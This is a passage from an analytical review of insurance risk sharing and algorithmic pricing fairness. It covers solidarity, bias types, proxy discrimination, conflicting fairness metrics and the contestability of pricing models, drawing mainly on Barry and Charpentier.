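Charpentier has since turned to a question that comes before pricing. In *Qui doit partager le risque avec qui ?* ("Who should share risk with whom?"), Charpentier (2026) observes that insurance both transfers and shares risk, and that people tend to confuse the two. The customer pays a fixed premium to transfer an uncertain loss to the insurer. The insurer then pools that loss with those of other customers, which shares the risk among them.

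Sharing risk requires deciding who belongs to the group and how its members divide the cost. When the insurer in the example replaces a single price of 1,000 euros with prices of 500 and 1,500, it changes how the cost is divided, but the group remains the same if everyone stays. At 5,500 euros, some of the 100 riskiest drivers can no longer pay, so the group changes too. Charpentier worries that arguments about the "fair price" focus on how to divide the cost and hide the more basic question of whom people are still willing to insure together.

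Charpentier looks for the origins of such groups in confraternities, trade funds and mutual aid societies. In eighteenth-century Paris, associations of journeymen collected regular contributions that entitled members to help in sickness, old age or incapacity. They also set entry conditions and sometimes age limits, and many such societies were moralising or exclusive. Charpentier credits them with freeing members from dependence on a benefactor's goodwill. Similarly, a homeowner today whose house burns down can receive several hundred thousand euros from strangers without owing them anything.

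This history makes it harder to see broad pooling as the natural form of insurance. Members of the early societies had strong solidarity partly because they kept other people out. Modern insurers pool strangers on a far larger scale, and a defender of solidarity has to explain why the pool should include the driver with a 55% risk. With Charpentier's distinction, that defender can ask a better question than whether a price is fair, but still has to justify including that driver.

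### Solidarity in disasters and epidemics

In a disaster, a group made up only of people at risk cannot cover its own losses. Suppose 1,000 homes stand on one flood plain, with a 1% chance each year of a flood that does 50,000 euros of damage to every home. The pure premium is 500 euros per home, so the owners collect 500,000 euros a year. When the flood comes, they need 50 million euros, or 100 years of premiums. They have to share the loss with people elsewhere, many of whom have little or no flood risk.

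Why those other people should contribute is a moral question, which Barry addressed in a 2023 article, *The moral economies of natural disasters insurance*, listed by Chaire PARI with the subtitle "solidarity or individual responsibility?". Barry and Charpentier's 2022 paper describes the disagreement. Some people hold that living in a dangerous area is a choice, so it is legitimate to charge for it. Others reply that poorer households often have no alternative to cheap housing in risky places. The paper traces the distinction to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who separated "option luck", the result of a person's own gambles, from "brute luck", over which the person has no control. More precise flood maps cannot settle which kind of luck applies, because they show how exposed a house is but not what else its owner could have afforded.

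In *Epidemic and Insurance*, Barry (2022) compares two fields that both rest on statistics but produce different forms of solidarity. In insurance, the group protects its members by pooling their risks, whereas in an epidemic, people endanger one another by spreading infection. Their dependence on each other gives them rights in insurance, such as a claim on the pool after an accident, but imposes duties in an epidemic, such as staying at home.

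Barry uses this distinction to interpret the low adoption of Covid-19 tracing apps, which warned people who had been near an infected person. She argues that one might have expected the apps to succeed, because epidemiology and the new data technologies view the individual and the collective similarly. She accepts that there were legitimate doubts about the apps, but she also thinks people confused the two kinds of solidarity and judged a tool based on duties by the expectations they had formed from insurance.

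Low uptake could have a simpler cause. A tracing app mostly benefits the people its user might infect, so a self-interested person has little reason to install it, even without any confusion. Telematics still meets resistance even though it offers users a discount. Barry's distinction is perhaps more useful for insurance itself. Once an app scores every journey and coaches the driver, policyholders start to have duties of care towards the pool as well as rights against it. Cevolini and Esposito argue differently but have a similar worry, that a renewed focus on individual responsibility will undermine the sharing of losses.

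### Premiums as a way of governing behaviour

The usual defence of making people responsible in this way is that it prevents accidents. If the driver with a 15% risk pays 1,500 euros but could pay 500 by driving as safely as the others, the price is a signal and an incentive to improve. Barry (2024) traces the origins of this idea in *From small to big data*, which treats insurance as a technology for governing hazards and argues that the premium became its main tool in the second half of the twentieth century. The idea of the premium as a signal arose within rational choice theory, and it makes sense only if policyholders are as calculating as economics textbooks assume.

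Behavioural economists later showed that people often do not calculate in this way, and Barry thinks their findings should have made the signal theory obsolete. Insurers instead combined the theory with the findings. Behavioural insurance uses big data to compute an individual risk score, supposedly the ultimate risk-based premium, and adds rewards designed for people who respond to nudges. Barry studied two pilot products and found that the rewards affecting the premium were largely disconnected from the scores. Lehtonen, Cevolini and Esposito (2026) argue more generally in *Insurance and Social Theory* that insurance has theories of action and society built into it. The products Barry studied combine two incompatible theories of action.

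Two pilots are too few to show how common this is, though the vouchers and cashback that Cevolini and Esposito describe are consistent with it. The case for the signal theory is also stronger than Barry's history suggests. The theory requires only that enough drivers respond to money, not that they be perfectly rational. Telematics could also improve the signal. A driver with a 5% annual risk of an accident has one about every 20 years and so learns very little from claims, whereas an app can give feedback on every journey.

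But drivers may respond to the money without driving any better. In a 2017 article listed on Freakonometrics, Charpentier, Arthur David and Romuald Élie studied bonus-malus systems, in which a claim raises the next premium and a year without one lowers it. They calculated the size of loss below which a driver is better off paying for the repair and keeping the discount. The insurer then receives fewer claims, although there may have been just as many accidents. Rewards that have little to do with the risk score create a similar problem. They still influence what people do, as Foucault's idea of governmentality would suggest, but earning a voucher for using the app doesn't show that a driver has become less likely to crash.

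## Discrimination by pricing algorithms and the right to contest them

An insurance premium depends on the variables in the insurer's pricing model, even when the insurer offers rewards for using an app. People have disputed those variables for more than a century. In 1909 the insurance regulator in Kansas wanted to protect small buyers of fire insurance, who paid much more than large industrial firms for the same risk. He defined a tariff as "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treats similar risks alike. Charpentier and Barry trace later disputes over pricing to this rule, which doesn't specify who decides whether two risks are similar.

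They published three versions of their argument. The May 2022 preprint, subtitled "New Rags for an Old Man?", presents algorithmic bias as largely an old problem in a new form. A French version followed that December, and in 2023 the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published *Melting contestation*. All three sort complaints about insurance prices into the same three types of bias. The journal version adds an argument about why machine learning could make it harder for people to complain together.

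### Three types of bias

An insurer's prices reflect plain prejudice when its classes do not match real differences in risk, as with a tariff based on star signs. Barry and Charpentier's main historical case is American life insurance in the late nineteenth century, when insurers charged everyone the same premium but paid claims differently depending on skin colour. Several states passed laws against discrimination, and in 1884 Massachusetts banned insurers from charging Black and white customers different premiums. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician backed by the insurer Prudential, responded in 1896 with a book on the higher mortality of Black Americans. He argued that equal premiums would be statistically unfair, so insurers could obey the law only by refusing Black customers.

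This case fits the definition badly, because Black Americans did die younger on average. Barry and Charpentier object that Hoffman chose partial populations for his comparisons and that he blamed race itself for a difference others would have explained by living conditions. The second objection concerns a mistake about causes, which they treat as a separate type of bias. The French version addresses this overlap by saying that the typology describes how people see a bias, so the same variable can move from one type to another.

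Barry and Charpentier argue that the data used in machine learning already contain prejudice, even though software selects the variables and sensors collect much of the data. People on the margins of the formal economy leave fewer digital records, so a model learns less about them. Records also reflect how people were treated. In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network to identify low-risk pneumonia patients, and it included people with asthma. Those patients had done well because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them faster.

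A variable can also predict losses without causing them. In American class actions over pricing by sex, women argued that their motor claims cost less only because they drove less, so insurers should price by mileage instead. Credit scores, which rate how reliably people repay their debts, have caused a similar dispute since the 1990s. Insurers said that people who are careful with money are also careful drivers. Critics showed that the scores predicted whether people would file a claim after an accident, but not whether they would have an accident, and concluded that the scores measured economic status. If they are right, the main complaint becomes that insurers charge people more for being poor, rather than that the variable doesn't cause losses.

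Causes can take decades to establish. Hoffman, who had been very wrong about race, had concluded by 1931 that smoking increased the risk of several cancers. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher still argued that the same genes might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer, and American actuaries did not add smoking to their standard mortality tables until the 1980s.

Opaque models make it harder to argue about causes. In a 2017 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that people always chose a black box with 99% accuracy over an interpretable model with 90%. Researchers have since tried to predict car accidents from images of drivers' homes. If such an image raises a driver's premium, the driver can hardly dispute the reason, because no one has explained it. Such models were still rare in insurance when Barry and Charpentier wrote.

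Finally, a society may refuse to price a variable even when it truly causes the risk. Most countries ban the use of genetic data in health insurance, so that all policyholders share the cost of a risk nobody chose. Barry and Charpentier cite the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who expect an algorithm without genetic test results to infer the same risk from other data, such as spending or television habits. This is proxy discrimination, in which a permitted variable stands in for a forbidden one. After states banned pricing by race, American insurers deliberately used location instead, and a federal survey in the 1960s found that many financial institutions refused to serve mainly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. A machine-learning model can produce the same effect without anyone intending it.

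### Why deleting a variable can fail

A 2004 European directive required equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, but it let insurers price by sex if they had statistics to justify it. In 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats that this exemption would end for premiums and benefits in December 2012.

The reasons for the ruling matter for Barry's typology. Charpentier and Barry write that the court rejected sex because it was merely correlated with the real cause of accidents. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor ACPR, write instead that pricing by sex violated the principle of equality even where the statistics supported it. On their account, better evidence about causes would not have made it lawful.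 The preprint also attributes to the 2011 decision a remark that sex is an "inseparable characteristic" over which the insured person has no influence, but the references in the French version show that the remark comes from a 2010 opinion by the court's Advocate General. The same opinion accepts pricing by age, because everyone passes through every age and takes a turn at paying more. Charpentier and Barry reply that this argument holds only if the rules stay the same for a lifetime.

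An adapted version of the driver example from earlier sections shows what a ban does. Suppose low-mileage drivers cost an insurer 700 euros a year and high-mileage drivers 1,100, whatever their sex. Half the drivers are women, and 75% of the women and 25% of the men have low mileage. An insurer that prices by mileage alone does not use sex, but women still pay 800 euros on average and men 1,000.

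Now suppose the insurer does not know anyone's mileage. Before the ban it would charge women 800 euros and men 1,000, and afterwards it would charge everyone 900. Suppose it also records a detail such as the car's model, which correctly indicates the driver's sex 90% of the time and reveals nothing else about mileage. Drivers whose cars suggest that they are women cost 820 euros on average, and the others cost 980. If the insurer charges those prices, women pay 836 euros on average and men pay 964. The proxy restores 128 euros of the original 200-euro difference.

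According to Chhun and colleagues, the ban in theory covers such proxies unless the insurer can justify them. The European Commission's guidance allows insurers to price car insurance by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is directly linked to risk. It does not allow pricing by the driver's height, which is only a proxy for sex. The guidance therefore depends on telling true risk factors from proxies, which Barry and Charpentier consider very difficult.

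A regulator could instead require that women and men pay the same on average. If the insurer adds 100 euros to every woman's premium and takes 100 off every man's, both groups average 900. But a woman then pays 200 euros more than a man who drives as much as she does (800 against 600 at low mileage, and 1,200 against 1,000 at high mileage). The insurer also has to ask for each customer's sex to set the price.

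Barry and Charpentier conclude that insurers can never charge men and women the same average premium while also charging the same price to people who differ only in sex. This is too strong, because a flat premium for everyone does both. But a flat premium ignores mileage, which exposes an insurer with competitors to adverse selection, so most insurers do have to choose between the two.

European law has mostly accepted differences in the average prices women and men pay. Chhun and colleagues read the 2011 ruling as restricting the variables used in a pricing model, not the prices it produces. Insurers may still use vehicle characteristics, place of residence or a no-claims record where the risk justifies it, so average prices may continue to differ.

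Barry and Charpentier quote a stronger claim from Charpentier's work, that in most realistic cases deleting a sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination. The mileage example does not show amplification, since the difference either survives the ban or partly returns. But it supports their more practical point that an insurer needs to know customers' sex to check whether it prices women and men differently.

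### When measures of fairness conflict

Computer scientists have proposed many ways to measure whether a model is fair to different groups. Chhun and colleagues sort them into three families and compare them using 200 loan applicants. In group A, 80 of the 100 applicants would repay, compared with 50 of the 100 in group B. "Independence" requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. "Separation" requires it to make errors at the same rate in both groups, so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in either. "Sufficiency" requires its decisions to be equally reliable for both groups, so that the same share of approved borrowers repay in each. The table shows the results of their three scenarios.

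| Rule the bank follows | Approved in A and B | Good borrowers approved in A and B | Approved borrowers who repay in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 60 and 60 | 75% and 100% | 100% and 83% |
| Separation | 74 and 50 | 90% and 90% | 97% and 90% |
| Sufficiency | 80 and 40 | 95% and 76% | 95% and 95% |

When repayment rates differ between groups, no realistic model can satisfy even two of these rules at once. Much of the argument over COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict reoffending, comes from this conflict. ProPublica journalists found that it had labelled as high-risk 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. The software's defenders replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, because the journalists were testing for separation and the defenders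 for sufficiency.

In insurance, sufficiency is close to actuarial fairness. It requires that people who pay the same premium have the same average losses, whichever group they belong to. Pricing by mileage meets this standard in the driver example but fails independence, because women and men pay different premiums on average. *Fairness and Risk* argues that insurers therefore have to choose one criterion over the others, and uses moral philosophy to make the choice. In their preprint, Barry and Charpentier say only that the compromise depends on the context. By 2023 they had a more basic objection to the measures.

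### From transparency to collective dispute

Barry and Charpentier end the preprint by asking whether insurers should keep their old printed tariffs. They say these would guarantee contestability, because every variable is explicit, but not fairness. They compare contestability with the requirement that a scientific theory be falsifiable. In the French version, they add that new algorithms must be contestable too. In both versions, the main obstacle is that nobody can see how the algorithm works.

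Barry and Charpentier argue in their summary of the journal version that explaining the algorithm may not be enough. Fairness measures compare groups that somebody has already decided to protect, and groups win protection through public debate and sometimes lawsuits. American women won it in the late 1970s, when feminists campaigned against pricing by sex, and the Supreme Court ruled against its use in pension plans in 1978 and 1983. An auditor working before then might have had no reason to compare women's premiums with men's.

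Some groups affected by pricing algorithms are still not recognised as protected. Charpentier and Barry's French article describes "price optimisation", in which an insurer sets prices partly by how likely a customer is to leave if the price rises. Loyal customers can then pay more than others with the same risk. A standard check for bias by sex or ethnicity would not cover this, because nobody treats loyal customers as a protected group.

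Barry and Charpentier also worry that people who receive individual explanations of their price will see it as a personal matter and not join others to dispute it. The formulas behind complex models do not reduce to a table, so the software usually explains a single result. A driver might learn that an address added 120 euros to the premium and night driving another 80. That helps the driver correct a wrong address, but it does not show what the insurer charges across the whole district, which anyone could look up in a printed tariff.

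This conjecture is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that personal explanations have had this effect. Drivers can also compare their explanations, and outsiders can compare prices without any explanation. In 2017 a ProPublica team that analysed American car insurance by postcode found that average liability premiums were 10% higher in areas associated with minorities. An earlier study had put the difference for mainly Black areas at 70%. The gap between these estimates shows how uncertain such comparisons can be, but the researchers found a pattern that no single driver could have seen.

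The old tables are also a doubtful model. Skin colour remained in American life insurance tables until after the Second World War, although laws against its use dated from the 1880s. The legal historian Mary Heen, whom Charpentier and Barry cite, thinks the law mattered less than the lessons of Nazism, which led the industry's professional bodies to rethink race. People could see the variable for half a century, but those it harmed had too little power to remove it. To contest a tariff, people therefore need organisation and political rights as well as a tariff they can read.

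The comparison with falsifiable theories works for only some disputes. Claims data can show that star signs do not predict accidents or that a black box predicts badly, so in that sense an opaque model is as falsifiable as a table. But data cannot settle whether people with a genetic disease should pay for it themselves. For that dispute, people need to know which variables affect the price and have a forum that can change those variables.

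### What audits can find

Audits are the main alternative to waiting for a dispute. In workshops with French banks and insurers in 2025, Chhun and colleagues found that firms almost always checked one characteristic at a time, such as sex. A model can pass that check and still treat women under 25 badly. The discussion paper describes algorithms that search combinations of variables for the groups with the most unequal results, including groups nobody had thought to examine. Barry and Charpentier are therefore wrong if they mean that only public dispute can make a group visible.

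Such a search still depends on the data a firm holds. Most of the firms in the workshops collected little sensitive information beyond sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some policies. An insurer with no record of ethnic origin cannot directly check whether its prices disadvantage an ethnic minority. The EU's AI Act allows firms to process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect bias in high-risk systems. In July 2026 this provision was under discussion as part of a wider revision. The high-risk category covers pricing in life and health insurance but not car insurance.

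Statistical tests can also mislead. If an auditor checks 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent bias in a perfectly fair model. With small groups, a test can easily miss a real bias. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports a proposal by the researcher Fei Huang that insurers should have to prove their prices fair by showing that any difference between groups stays within a tolerance set by the regulator. An insurer could then no longer pass just because it had too few customers in a group for a test to detect bias. This could protect people who have never organised a complaint, but somebody would still have to choose the groups and the tolerance.

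Barry and Charpentier's argument is strongest on those choices. Chhun and colleagues themselves distinguish a disparity, which is any systematic difference between groups, from discrimination, which requires a judgement that the difference is unacceptable. An algorithm can find a disparity, but people have to judge whether it is acceptable, and they may do so only after someone has complained.

Charpentier, Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté structure it around three pillars in their 2025 PARI working paper, and these roughly match the three types of bias. Actuarial fairness excludes classes that misstate the risk, causality excludes mere correlations, and solidarity covers true causes whose cost people decide to share. According to the Institut Louis Bachelier's presentation of the paper, accurate prices can deepen social inequalities, solidarity can make the market less efficient, and claims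 about causes sometimes rest on assumptions nobody can verify. If mileage causes accidents, actuarial fairness and causality both favour premiums of 700 and 1,100 euros, whereas solidarity could favour 900 for everyone. Insurers and regulators using the framework are meant to make that trade-off explicit, but a call for balance between the pillars does not determine which price to charge.

Chhun and colleagues cite Barry only for a historical point. In a footnote, they cite her French article with Charpentier as evidence that ideas about acceptable variables change over time, with the example of skin colour in American life insurance. Their discussion paper does not cite *Melting contestation*. Barry may have influenced the paper beyond this footnote, since at least six of the other works it cites also appear in the French article, and it explains in much the same way why competition leads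 insurers to segment.

The discussion paper, which the ACPR published for consultation and not as its official position, leaves the main decisions to firms. It says that data scientists should not settle questions of fairness alone, and that boards could approve a written policy and ask for regular reports. Customers become involved after the system is in use, when firms can give them ways to contest its decisions, particularly those that seriously affect individuals. That would help a driver with a wrong address on file, but Barry and Charpentier fear that individual complaints of this kind could replace collective dispute.
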